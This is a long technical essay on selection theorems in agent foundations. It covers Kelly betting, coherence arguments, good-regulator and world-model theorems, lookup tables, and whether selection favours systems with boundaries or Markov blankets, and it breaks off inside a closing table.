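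Staking everything gives the highest average wealth, but after ten rounds all of that wealth belongs to the 0.6% of bettors who have won every time, and everyone else is ruined. With probability 1, a bettor who stakes 20% each round eventually overtakes any bettor who stakes a different fixed fraction.

The result also implies that more accurate beliefs make wealth grow faster. A bettor who thinks the probability of winning is $q$ and follows Kelly's rule stakes $2q-1$. If the true probability is $p$, this bettor's log wealth grows by $D(p\,\|\,\tfrac12) - D(p\,\|\,q)$ per round, so a wrong belief reduces growth by its KL divergence from the truth. Believing 0.55 when the truth is 0.6 lowers growth by about 0.005 nats per round, and after 1,000 rounds the bettor typically has 1/163 as much money as one with the correct belief. But someone who stakes 20% out of habit does just as well as someone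 who has worked out the odds, so the theorem determines the bettor's behaviour but not what produces it.

The bettor's input (the bet on offer), output (the stake) and wealth are all premises of the theorem. Before applying it, we also have to decide where the bettor ends, because that affects which stake selection favours. Suppose a million organisms each stake everything on a separate toss, where a winner leaves two offspring and a loser leaves none. About 600,000 win, so the lineage grows by 20%. If each instead stakes a fifth of its expected offspring, the lineage grows by only 4%. Selection now favours staking everything, because the organisms' luck averages out across the lineage. If one toss decides the fate of the whole lineage, selection again favours the 20% stake.

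### Coherence arguments

*Understanding Selection Theorems*, an introduction to Wentworth's programme, describes a cleaning robot that prefers a polished floor until it has polished the floor, and then prefers an unpolished one, so it applies and removes polish forever. If polish costs money, the robot keeps paying and gains nothing.

Coherence arguments generalise from cases like this. Their premises are a set of possible states of the world, bets whose payoffs depend on the state, and an agent that chooses among the bets. A strategy is *dominated* if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. The conclusion is that an agent with an undominated strategy acts as if it assigned probabilities to the states and maximised expected utility.

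Suppose there are three bets on the weather, with payoffs in units of utility.

| Bet | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella seller | 10 | 0 |
| Ice-cream seller | 0 | 10 |
| Safe bond | 4 | 4 |

Tossing a coin to choose between the two sellers gives an average of 5 in either weather, which dominates the bond. The bond also isn't the best choice under any probability of rain, because at least one seller always has an expected payoff of 5 or more. In general, every undominated strategy is the best choice under some probabilities. The plotted payoffs of all strategies, including random mixtures, form a convex shape, and every undominated strategy lies on its upper edge. A straight line can touch the shape at the strategy's point without cutting through it, and the slope of the line gives probabilities for which the strategy is best.

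Wentworth points out that the agent can interact with its environment only through the specified bets. *Understanding Selection Theorems* adds that most versions assume a resource that everyone can measure and exchange. Physics contains no such resource, and even reproductive fitness is only a label that biologists find useful. The introduction argues that a better theorem would derive the resource instead of assuming it.

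Standard coherence arguments also assume that the agent's choices don't depend on any internal state. Wentworth's *subagents* variant drops this assumption. For example, one part of a person might care only about pay and another only about holiday, and the person changes jobs only if one part gains and neither loses.

| Job | Pay | Days of holiday |
|---|---|---|
| P | £60,000 | 20 |
| Q | £50,000 | 30 |
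| R | £49,000 | 29 |

The person will trade R for Q, but won't trade P for either of them, or either of them for P. No single utility function fits these choices, because refusing to trade in either direction suggests that P is exactly as good as Q and exactly as good as R, yet the person prefers Q to R. Even so, no cycle of trades can leave this person worse off, since every trade they accept benefits one part of them and harms neither. Wentworth concludes that such a system has several utility functions and settles on outcomes where none can be increased without reducing another. He has proved this only for choices that don't involve chance.

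Financial markets are one example, since traders with different aims need not behave collectively like one trader with a single utility function. The theorem still assumes the market's outer boundary, but it no longer implies that the market contains only one agent.

### Being dominated and being selected against

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems people usually cite do not show that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for example, proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. One axiom is *completeness*, which requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Their theorem doesn't show what happens to an agent that violates this axiom.

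Another argument is supposed to show that incomplete preferences can leave a person worse off. Someone who prefers job Q to job R, but has no preference between P and either of them, might trade Q for P and then P for R, and end up with a worse job than they started with. Thornley replies that the person can follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up Q, they would refuse R. The person has to remember past choices to follow this rule, but can leave their preferences incomplete.

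Wentworth and David Lorell argued the same year that incomplete preferences still waste opportunities. Suppose a coin toss will determine tomorrow's offer, either £10,000 more pay and one day less holiday, or ten days more holiday and £1,000 less pay. Each offer makes one part of the agent worse off, so that part would veto it. If the parts agree today to accept whichever offer comes, they gain £4,500 and 4.5 days on average. Agreements like this push the parts towards a single utility function. But the parts must be able to foresee such offers and make binding agreements, so the argument adds premises about the inside of the agent.

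A dominated strategy may survive selection. Wentworth acknowledges that coherence theorems don't directly concern selection, and expects the better strategy to win only if all else is equal. An agent has to face the losing trades often enough for them to matter. Suppose a cycle in an animal's preferences reduces its offspring by a thousandth, but only once in a thousand generations. The average disadvantage is one in a million, and in a population of 10,000, chance outweighs any disadvantage much smaller than about one in 10,000. Selection also has to be able to reach the better strategy, and a brain that keeps its preferences consistent may use more energy than it saves.

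The inference also fails in the other direction. In Kelly's game, selection eliminates the strategy of staking everything, even though that strategy is undominated and coherent. It is undominated because it earns more than any other if every bet wins, and coherent because it maximises expected wealth. *Understanding Selection Theorems* is therefore wrong to conclude that selection for a resource favours agents that maximise the expected amount of that resource, since selection in Kelly's game favours those that maximise its expected logarithm.

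In a comment on Wentworth's post, Thomas Kwa concluded that any argument from coherence should ultimately be an argument about selection. To make such an argument, we need to know which trades occur, which strategies can arise and how success leads to survival.

### Regulators and their models

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their regulator observes a system's state $S$ and chooses a response $R$, and $S$ and $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. A good regulator minimizes the entropy of $Z$, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

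Suppose a regulator sometimes heats a room to 20° in cold weather and sometimes to 22°. If it always produced whichever of the two temperatures was more common overall, the entropy of the room's temperature would fall. The best regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each state. If it also never uses two responses where one would do, its response is a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model.

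In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that Conant and Ashby's theorem applies only to good regulators without unnecessary complexity, not to every good regulator as its title claims. The "model" can also be empty. If a room stays at 20° whatever anyone does, a regulator that does nothing is perfect, and its "model" of the room is a constant function. The theorem's measure of success, low entropy, is also a strange goal, because a room that is always at 50° scores as well as one that is always at 20°.

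Wentworth's repaired version makes the regulator store its observations, $X$, in a memory, $M$, before it learns which task it will face. It also changes the regulator's goal to scoring high on the task with as little memory as possible. If the tasks are varied enough, the best memory contains exactly the information in $P(S \mid X)$, the probability of each state given the observations.

For example, a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. The regulator sees three tosses, then learns the price of a ticket that pays £1 if the coin favours heads.

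| Heads seen | Possible sequences | Probability that the coin favours heads | Buy at £0.10? | Buy at £0.50? | Buy at £0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.015 | No | No | No |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 3 | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1 | 0.985 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the price is always £0.50, the memory only has to record whether most tosses were heads. If all three prices are possible, it has to distinguish all four rows. It never has to distinguish sequences within a row, because they lead to the same probability. The general proof works the same way. When two observations lead to different probabilities, some task has a different best response for each, so the memory must distinguish them. Distinguishing observations that lead to the same probability wastes memory.

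The range of tasks determines how much the regulator has to know. But a memory that only counts heads satisfies the theorem without having to calculate any probabilities. The theorem assumes the diagram of observation, memory, task and response.

Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem differently. Their agent has internal states, a rule that gives an action for each state, and a rule that updates the state after each sensory input. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined agent–environment states, such as those with a comfortable temperature. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the combined system never leaves after starting there.

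An observer can use this closed set to attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in state $x$, it "believes" that the environment is in one of the states the set pairs with $x$. The combined system stays in the set, so after each action and input the new belief still includes the true state. These beliefs may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model.

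The definition starts with fixed sets of possible actions and sensor readings, called the interface. Apart from a technical choice about timing, it treats agent and environment alike. The observer decides to call a thermostat the regulator and the room its environment, although one could equally say that the room regulates the thermostat.

### Causal models from good decisions

A model in Conant and Ashby's sense may contain no information about how the world works. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a stronger result about agents that still decide well when their world changes. The agent makes one decision, possibly after some observations, and knows how the world has changed. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. The theorem requires low regret after every local intervention on the environment's variables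 and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable's value without making it depend on any other variable.

The conclusion is that someone who knows only the agent's policy and utility function can recover the causal graph of everything that affects the utility, along with its probabilities. If the agent is optimal, the recovery is exact. If its regret is small, the errors in the probabilities are at most proportional to the regret, and some weak causal links may be missing.

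The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose rain has probability 0.8, and the agent earns 1 point if it carries an umbrella and it rains, or if it leaves the umbrella at home and it stays dry. We tell the agent that someone will prevent rain with probability $x$. An optimal agent carries the umbrella as long as $0.8(1-x) > 0.5$, so it switches at $x = 0.375$. An observer who doesn't know the chance of rain can calculate it from this switching point as $0.5/(1-0.375) = 0.8$.

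The same method reveals the direction of causes. Suppose that a second variable is high half the time, and that rain has probability 0.9 when it is high and 0.7 when it is low. The variable could be humidity, which helps cause rain, or the reading of an instrument that responds to rain. The correlations are the same in both cases, but if we force the variable to a value, the agent's switching points differ between the two.

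| Second variable | Switching point when we force it high | Switching point when we force it low |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to cause rain | 0.444 | 0.286 |
| Only responds to rain | 0.375 | 0.375 |

This premise resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, which also depends on whether behaviour changes when the world changes. Richens and Everitt require much more, because the new behaviour must also be good. The theorem has rare exceptions, such as when a variable affects the spread of the utility but not its average. Their proof covers only decisions that affect the utility but not the environment, such as carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the weather. They expect that the proof can be extended.

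The causal graph already has separate variables for the decision, its inputs and the utility. The agent's good performance then reveals the part of the graph outside the agent.

### World models from general competence

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents in a single environment with fixed rules and finitely many states. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. Given a goal, the agent chooses its actions without randomising. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

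Its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in one state leads to another, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

| True probability | Depth of goals | Permitted shortfall $\delta$ | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 101 | 0 | 0.061 |
| 0.75 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.087 |
| 0.75 | 10,001 | 0.5 | 0.009 |
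| 0.01 | 101 | 0 | 0.014 |

So even an agent that often fails must contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned much about such a rare event.

The proof uses goals that require the agent to bet on what will happen. For example, the mouse on an icy floor moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75. Its goal is to try to move right from the middle square ten times and either succeed at most $r$ times or succeed more than $r$ times. It must commit to one of these with its first action. The chance of at most seven successes is 0.474, and the chance of at most eight is 0.756. An optimal mouse therefore bets on "more than $r$" for $r$ up to 7 and on "at most $r$" for $r$ of 8 or more. Anyone who sees it switch at 8 can infer that its chance of moving as chosen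 is between about 0.74 and 0.84, and a goal with more attempts would narrow this range.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent aiming only at the next state needs no such model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

The method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

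The theorem implies less causal knowledge than the 2024 result does. An agent can be good at every goal in a fixed world without knowing whether one feature of the current state causes another. It needs that knowledge only if someone may intervene on those features.

### Chance, hidden states and memory

Two papers from 2026 extend the result to agents that randomise and can't see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that the model can be recovered from an agent that randomises if $\delta$ is below ½. At ½, the agent could toss a coin for every bet, so its choices would contain no information about the model.

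In the proof for hidden states, the best strategy for these goals after the first action is to wander at random. There is no time limit, so the agent eventually makes all the required attempts, even if it never knows where it is or whether it has achieved its goal. The proof works because the goals refer to the environment's true states. If they refer to the agent's observations instead, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent need not know anything about the transitions, so its policy doesn't reveal them. Whether the theorem holds can therefore depend on whether we define success on the environment's side of the boundary or the agent's.

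Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows randomisation and hidden states, and requires low regret only on average over a set of bets. If the two sides of a bet have success probabilities $u_L$ and $u_R$, and the agent chooses the worse side with probability $w$, its regret as a fraction of the best possible success is

$$\delta = w\,\frac{|u_L-u_R|}{\max(u_L,u_R)}.$$

Low regret therefore limits mistakes when one side is clearly better, and allows them when the bet is nearly even.

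Nayebi derives a need for memory from this. Suppose the coin in the earlier example lands heads with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another, the two histories are equally common, and the agent's memory is the same after both. The agent must bet the same way in both cases, so it is wrong half the time on average, and its regret is 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375. Any agent with a lower average regret on these two bets must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

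Tasks that fall into separate blocks favour memory with separate parts, and a mixture of regimes favours a lasting record of which regime is in force. Two agents with almost no regret and no unnecessary memory must encode the same distinctions in memory, apart from relabelling. Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make a distinction that its tasks never test.

The interface is more explicit here than in the earlier results. Nayebi gives the agent an extra output, a "report bit", that encodes its bet and has no effect on the environment. He argues that this loses no generality, since any agent could commit to a plan internally before acting.

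### Lookup tables

All these theorems start from an agent's behaviour, but very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A table that lists the right action for every possible history behaves exactly like a planning agent, but it contains no separate goal or model and does not search for good actions. Alex Altair's *agent structure problem* is the question of when good performance implies that a system is built like an agent.

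The Richens results do not rule out such a table. If it lists a good first action for every goal, the method for recovering a world model works on it too. Saying that an agent "contains a world model" therefore means that its policy carries the information. Richens and colleagues accept this and say their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

A limit on size makes the table implausible. If a system receives one bit at each of 100 steps, a complete table needs about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ entries, while a program that counts the ones might take a few lines. There are fewer than $2^k$ programs shorter than $k$ bits, so a short program can't store an arbitrary large table and has to use some regularity in the task.

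The regularity may be too simple to require an agent. "Stake 20%" is a very short program that solves Kelly's game perfectly. More general tasks require more of the program. If the odds vary, it needs a formula that takes them into account, and if the coin is unknown, it also needs a memory of past tosses. Cifuentes shows that in the setting of Richens and colleagues, the number of goals that offer only two alternatives grows like $2^{2n|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}$, where $n$ is the depth and $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With three states, two actions and depth 5, this is $2^{60}$, or about a billion billion.

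Altair conjectures, roughly, that a policy must have a structure close to that of an agent if it has a short description and performs well in a wide enough range of environments. Meeting both conditions makes it likely that the system computes its answers from reusable knowledge about the world. It doesn't show that the system has a separate goal or compares possible plans, because a short formula might give the right action directly. Wentworth's memory limit has a similar gap, since it constrains how much information the memory holds but not how the system processes it.

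DragonGod, commenting on Wentworth's post, questions whether "agent" is the right category. Language models that have only been pretrained are powerful products of optimisation but don't fit the usual picture of an agent. DragonGod would replace theorems about agents with theorems about whatever an optimisation process produces.

### Where the interface comes from

All five results in the table below take the interface between agent and environment as a premise.

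| Result | What the theorem takes as given | What it derives |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly betting | A bettor with wealth, bets and stakes | The stake that wins in the long run |
| Coherence arguments | A chooser, possible states and bets | Probabilities and utilities that fit the choices |
| Good Regulator, as repaired by Wentworth | Observation, memory, task and response | What information the memory holds |
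| Richens and Everitt | A decision, its inputs and a utility | A causal model of what affects the utility |
| Richens and colleagues | States, actions and goals | The probabilities of moving between states |

The theorems therefore support claims about what is inside an agent once we have identified its boundary, but none of them shows that selection would create that boundary.

One result mentioned in the comments on Wentworth's post relaxes the assumption of a fixed channel. Linda Linsefors and her co-authors, Caspar Oesterheld, Joar Skalse and James Bell, studied learning algorithms in environments that respond to the learner's probabilities of choosing each action as well as to the action it takes. Newcomb's problem has this form, since the predictor responds to the policy. They proved that a learner that estimates the value of each action can settle on a policy only if no other action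 would do better while the environment expects that policy. Such a learner can't settle on taking only the closed box, even though that policy is more profitable, because once the predictor has filled the box, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. In these environments, information about the learner's interior reaches the environment without passing through its actions, and this changes what selection by reward favours. The result still assumes a given list of actions.

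The theorems might still help us choose between candidate boundaries. Lewandowski and colleagues' construction turns any finite square in the Game of Life into a policy that faces a POMDP, even if the square is empty. An empty square has the right inputs and outputs but no competence, so we could draw many candidate boundaries and keep those whose contents achieve goals with low regret. The agents in the 2025 theorem receive their goals as an input, however, so to use it this way we would need to know how to give a region a goal. Someone who trains a robot can supply that input, but a bacterium has no channel for receiving a goal we choose.

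## Whether selection favours systems that keep a boundary

Selection theorems take boundaries for granted, but Critch gives a reason to expect them. He argues in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that systems which make decisions to perpetuate themselves tend to last longer and so become more common, which he calls "survival of the survivalists". Such a system also perpetuates its boundary, so if the argument works, we should expect many of the things around us to have boundaries.

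The argument could refer to any of three processes, which favour different systems. Fragile things may disappear while durable ones remain, things may reproduce and pass on their traits, or a designer or training procedure may select which things to keep.

### Filtering by persistence

Suppose a system that maintains its boundary has a 0.99 chance of surviving each time step, and one that doesn't has a 0.90 chance. We start with a million of each, and nothing reproduces.

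| Steps | Systems that maintain a boundary | Systems that don't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 904,000 | 349,000 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 605,000 | 5,150 | 117 |
| 100 | 366,000 | 27 | 13,800 |

The ratio grows by a factor of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1 at each step, so after 100 steps it has grown by a factor of $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. It grows this much only because no new systems arrive. If equal numbers of both kinds kept arriving, the ratio would settle at ten to one, because their average lifetimes are 100 steps and 10 steps.

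The calculation uses only the chance of survival, so it favours durability of any kind. Inert objects with a 0.999 chance of surviving each step would outnumber the systems that maintain a boundary by about 8,500 to one after 1,000 steps. The filter therefore favours rocks even more than organisms. Critch's argument works better for things that would fall apart without upkeep. A drop of protein and water soon breaks down unless something renews it, so the drops that maintain themselves last longest.

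Biologists have debated selection by persistence in discussing the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life on Earth regulates the planet's conditions for its own benefit. Critics objected that natural selection needs a population of reproducing things, and there is only one biosphere. The biologist W. Ford Doolittle replied that differences in survival are enough. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, agree that selection can work without reproduction, provided there is a population whose members vary. But they argue that selection without reproduction explains only why a trait persists or becomes common, not how it arose.

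They illustrate the difference with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. If every child in a class is good at music, that may be because the school admits only children who pass a music exam. The exam explains why the class contains these children and not others, but not how any of them learned to play. Persistence could similarly explain why most surviving things have boundaries, but not how any of them came to have one.

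Survivors may also have boundaries that did nothing to help them survive. Hermida and Okasha imagine that grey squirrels drive red squirrels to extinction because individual grey squirrels are better at finding food. The grey species survives, but selection acted on individual squirrels, not on species. Similarly, every boulder has a surface, but boulders last because they are hard.

Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, defend the Gaia hypothesis but call selection by survival "(almost) a tautological observation". They think it has explanatory power if the things that persist also change. Change matters because, according to *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, selection without replication and mutation may only sort the variety that existed at the start, which can only shrink.

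*From episodes to populations* (Adler, 2026) describes how new variety can arise without replication. Two basic elements, A and B, are always available and combine at random. The compound AB lasts 10 generations, ABAB lasts 50, and all other compounds fall apart immediately. As AB accumulates, two ABs are more likely to meet and form ABAB, which then accumulates too. Neither compound copies itself, but the population shifts towards the more stable one.

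Adler's model answers the objection about shrinking variety, but it does not produce boundaries. Lifetimes in the model depend on how strongly the parts hold together. Neither a peptide bond nor an ester has an interior to protect, yet Adler notes that in water the first lasts for years and the second breaks down within hours.

Selection by persistence is hardest to detect when there is only one system. If we toss a biased coin once and it lands heads, we can't tell whether the bias or chance was responsible. Hermida and Okasha argue that the same is true of a single lineage that survives after acquiring a helpful trait. Critch wants to apply his definition to humanity, which is also a single case, so humanity's survival so far doesn't show that its decisions preserved it.

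### Reproduction and design

Reproduction can spread a trait only if offspring tend to inherit it. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, describes heritable differences as the variation among individuals that comes from differences among their parents. A stronger membrane will not spread through a population if it results from an accident that leaves the offspring unchanged.

With inheritance, fragile things can outnumber durable ones. Suppose 1,000 durable objects each have a 0.99 chance of surviving a step and never reproduce. Another 1,000 objects are fragile, with a 0.90 chance of surviving a step, but each produces 0.2 offspring per step on average. The fragile population grows by a factor of 0.90 + 0.2 = 1.1 per step. After 100 steps, there are about 13.8 million fragile objects and 366 durable ones. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*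 describes the same principle in chemistry, where the outcome depends on how fast molecules replicate relative to how fast they are destroyed.

Reproduction can therefore favour a rule that kills the system following it. Most Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn, so each parent's boundary is lost, but their offspring inherit the rule that led the parents upstream. To describe this as a self-perpetuating system in Critch's sense, we would have to treat the whole lineage as the system.

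A designer can favour self-destruction more directly. Manufacturers produce electrical fuses in large numbers because fuses melt when the current is too high. A training procedure likewise keeps whatever raises a score, and the score need not reward survival. Systems chosen this way have boundaries only if boundaries help with the task or the designer wants them.

### Selection for internal divisions

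There is experimental evidence that selection can produce divisions inside a system. A network is *modular* if its nodes form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits on a computer. Circuits evolved to compute one fixed function were not modular, but circuits became modular when Kashtan and Alon changed the goal every 20 generations and built each goal from the same subproblems.

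Suppose a network takes eight pixels as input and must detect whether there is an object in both the left half and the right half. Later, the task changes to detecting an object in *either* half. A network that processes the halves separately needs to change only the last step, where it combines the two results, while one that mixes pixels from both halves throughout may need changes everywhere. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) also studies this effect, in a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

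Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modules can evolve even if the goal never changes, as long as selection penalises connections. They evolved networks on the eight-pixel task, where the goal was to detect objects in both halves. They did 50 runs under each of two selection rules, and each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. The first rule selected only for accuracy on the 256 possible patterns. The second also selected for short connections, but only a quarter of the time.

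They measured modularity with a score called $Q$. In its simplest form, $Q$ is the fraction of connections that fall within groups, minus the fraction expected if connections were random. Suppose two groups of three nodes are joined by one connection, and each node is connected to the other two in its group. Six of the seven connections are within groups, and we would expect half to be by chance, so $Q$ = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.36.

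| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity ($Q$) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a node that solves each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both halves" to "either half" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either half" to "both halves" | 222.5 | 12 |

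(The last two rows come from further experiments that began with networks that had already reached perfect accuracy.)

Selecting for accuracy alone didn't produce modular networks, because non-modular networks could also solve the task. Adding a penalty for connections pushed evolution towards modularity, because the perfectly accurate networks with the lowest penalty were modular. Making mutations remove connections ten times as often as they added them was not enough to have this effect.

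The penalty on wiring also increased modularity on a task that required information from all eight pixels together, though by less than on the task with two halves. An internal division can therefore result from selection for less wiring as well as from a natural division in the task.

These experiments show that selection can produce narrow interfaces. Four pixels can form 16 patterns, or up to 4 bits of information, but the rest of the network needs at most 1 bit, indicating whether the pattern contains an object. In 39% of runs, a single node on each side supplied this bit.

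A narrow interface differs from a Markov blanket, though. Clune and colleagues arranged their networks in layers, and each node received connections only from the layer before. Every middle layer is therefore an exact blanket between the layers on either side of it, even in the least modular network. Modularity instead measures how few connections cross a division.

The experiments also do not explain the boundary between an agent and its world. Clune and colleagues fixed the inputs and outputs before evolution began, and nothing in the environment could damage a network or rewrite its connections. Selection acted on whole networks, so the modules did not survive or reproduce separately. A penalty on connections with the outside world might reduce leaks, but it would also count against useful senses, and the organism with the smallest penalty would have no connections with the world at all.

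### When selection opens or merges boundaries

Some of the most important changes in the history of life involved organisms giving up part of their separation from other organisms. The mitochondria in our cells descend from bacteria that began to live inside another cell more than a billion years ago, an arrangement called endosymbiosis. Mitochondria have since lost most of their ancestors' genes or passed them to the host's nucleus, and they now import most of their proteins from the host cell. Their membranes still form a physical boundary, but a mitochondrion can no longer follow the decision rule of a free-living bacterium.

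In the transition to multicellular life, cells stayed together after dividing and came to depend on one another. Many animal cells exchange small molecules directly through channels that connect them. Muscle cells fuse into long fibres with many nuclei, and some cells destroy themselves when they receive a signal from the rest of the body. Selection among whole organisms can favour these traits even though they weaken or remove the boundaries of individual cells.

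Suppose a cell living alone leaves an average of 1.05 descendants per step, and a cell in a merged group leaves 1.10. If the two lineages start at the same size, the merged one is about 105 times as large after 100 steps. The number of boundaries lost in the merger affects this result only if it changes how many descendants the cells leave.

Critch's two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, open their boundaries only temporarily. They join, exchange genetic material and separate, remaining two organisms. The exchange allows them to renew their nuclei, and in several species a lineage that goes too long without this renewal dies out. A paramecium whose boundary never opened could therefore be at a disadvantage.

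Even if Bailey opens its boundary according to its own decision rule, the exchange may change that rule. Bailey then builds a new working nucleus from a mix of its own genes and Alex's, and may behave somewhat differently as a result.

A virus, like a mating partner, brings foreign genes into a cell, but it often kills the cell. Infiltration, measured in bits, could be the same in both cases, so we can't predict from the amount of leakage which way selection will act. Selection seems more likely to favour organisms that control when their boundaries open than those that keep them as closed as possible.

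### Norms about boundaries

Critch conjectures that when living systems form colonies, standard ways of respecting each other's boundaries tend to emerge. He calls this speculation but thinks there is a theorem behind it. He compares respect for boundaries to the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that people settle on because it stands out to all of them. Critch thinks boundaries stand out because we can define them using information and causation, without referring to anyone's preferences. As an example of such a norm, he cites the Belmont Report, which requires scientists to respect the autonomy of the people they study.

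However, being able to recognise a boundary is not a reason to respect it. A predator may be very good at locating its prey's skin and still bite through it. Suppose two organisms meet, and each can respect or breach the other's boundary. The table gives the payoff to the first organism.

| | Other respects | Other breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Respects** | 3 | 0 |
| **Breaches** | 5 | 1 |

If the two systems meet only once, each does better by breaching, whatever the other does. Now suppose they meet again with probability $w$ after each meeting, and each respects the other's boundary until the other breaches, then breaches forever. Continuing to respect the boundary gives an expected total payoff of $3/(1-w)$, and breaching gives $5 + w/(1-w)$. Respect does at least as well if $w$ is ½ or more.

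Even then, respecting each other's boundaries is only one of several stable arrangements. If $w$ is high enough, for example, the two could take turns breaching them, for an average payoff of 2.5. Critch's idea about focal points is more useful here, because it could explain why organisms settle on one arrangement. But they would still have to agree on where the boundaries are, and many possible boundaries have low leakage.

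A commenter on Critch's post argues that boundaries are a product of coordination, and that we have come to treat them as ends in themselves because they work so well. A baby starts life inside its mother and acquires boundaries gradually, and a dying person may lose them over several years. Two people locked in a small closet cannot keep any personal space, but they still have to coordinate. The commenter would therefore ask which boundaries suit a given situation and goal, instead of starting with fixed boundaries.

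Another commenter replied that boundaries are not things that people "set" or "establish". The two commenters are partly talking about different kinds of boundary. A cell membrane blocks many molecules whether or not anyone cooperates, but personal space exists only as long as other people keep their distance. The first commenter's argument is convincing for personal space. It also raises a problem for Critch's conjecture, because if a boundary exists only because there is a norm of respecting it, the boundary can't explain how that norm arose.

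### Causal power and Markov blankets

Hallgren argued in a 2023 post that seeking power is equivalent to minimising free energy. The unpublished draft *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026) uses this idea to claim that selection drives systems towards Markov blankets. It measures the *causal power* of a subsystem $A$ by the share of our uncertainty about the future that disappears once we know $A$:

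$$\mathrm{CP}(A) = \frac{I(\text{Future};A)}{H(\text{Future})}.$$

According to the draft, selection favours systems with high causal power because they control their own futures. The draft then equates high causal power with low uncertainty about the environment, and claims that a system achieves this by forming a blanket. It contains no proof, simulation or data to support the claim.

The result depends on whether causal power is measured over the system's own future or the future of the whole world. An unchanging rock has the highest possible causal power over its own future, because its present state fully determines its next state. When the future of the whole world is used instead, adding parts to $A$ never lowers its causal power, so the whole world, which has no boundary, scores at least as high as any part of it.

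Low uncertainty about the environment is also different from causal power. In the following examples, the environment is a fair coin that has already landed, and the future is a single bit.

| System | Uncertainty about the environment | Causal power |
|---|---|---|
| It sees the coin, but a new toss determines the future | 0 bits | 0 |
| It cannot see the coin, but its own random bit determines the future | 1 bit | 1 |

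A system can also reduce its uncertainty about the environment without a blanket. If its interior copies the environment directly, bypassing $P$, no uncertainty remains, but the infiltration is 1 bit. The draft also suggests that selection minimises the information shared across the boundary. This conflicts with reducing uncertainty, because a system whose observations share little information with the environment remains uncertain about it.

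The second half of the draft uses *effective information* to find the right level of description. Effective information measures how much knowing a system's present state reduces uncertainty about its next state, if all present states are equally likely. Suppose a system has four states. From any of the first three, it moves to one of those three at random, and it never leaves the fourth. Effective information is 2 − ¾ log₂ 3 = 0.81 bits. If we merge the first three states into one, the system has two states and always stays in the one it starts in, so effective information rises to 1 bit.

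The draft claims that for systems under selection, the level with the most effective information is also where blankets form. But merging *states* of a whole system is different from dividing its *variables* into inside and outside, and the draft does not prove that one determines the other. Researchers could test the claim by evolving systems in a simulation and checking whether the two methods agree more often than in systems that have not undergone selection.

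### What a selection theorem for boundaries would need

A selection theorem for boundaries would have to start with a world in which nobody has marked the agent, its inputs or its outputs. It would need a measure for comparing ways to divide that world, and a selection process defined independently of that measure. Its conclusion would also have to go beyond the tautology that durable things last. Some of these requirements have already been met.

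| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A world with no marked interface | Grid worlds with local rules, and Critch's Markov chain | Conditions under which boundaries are likely to appear |
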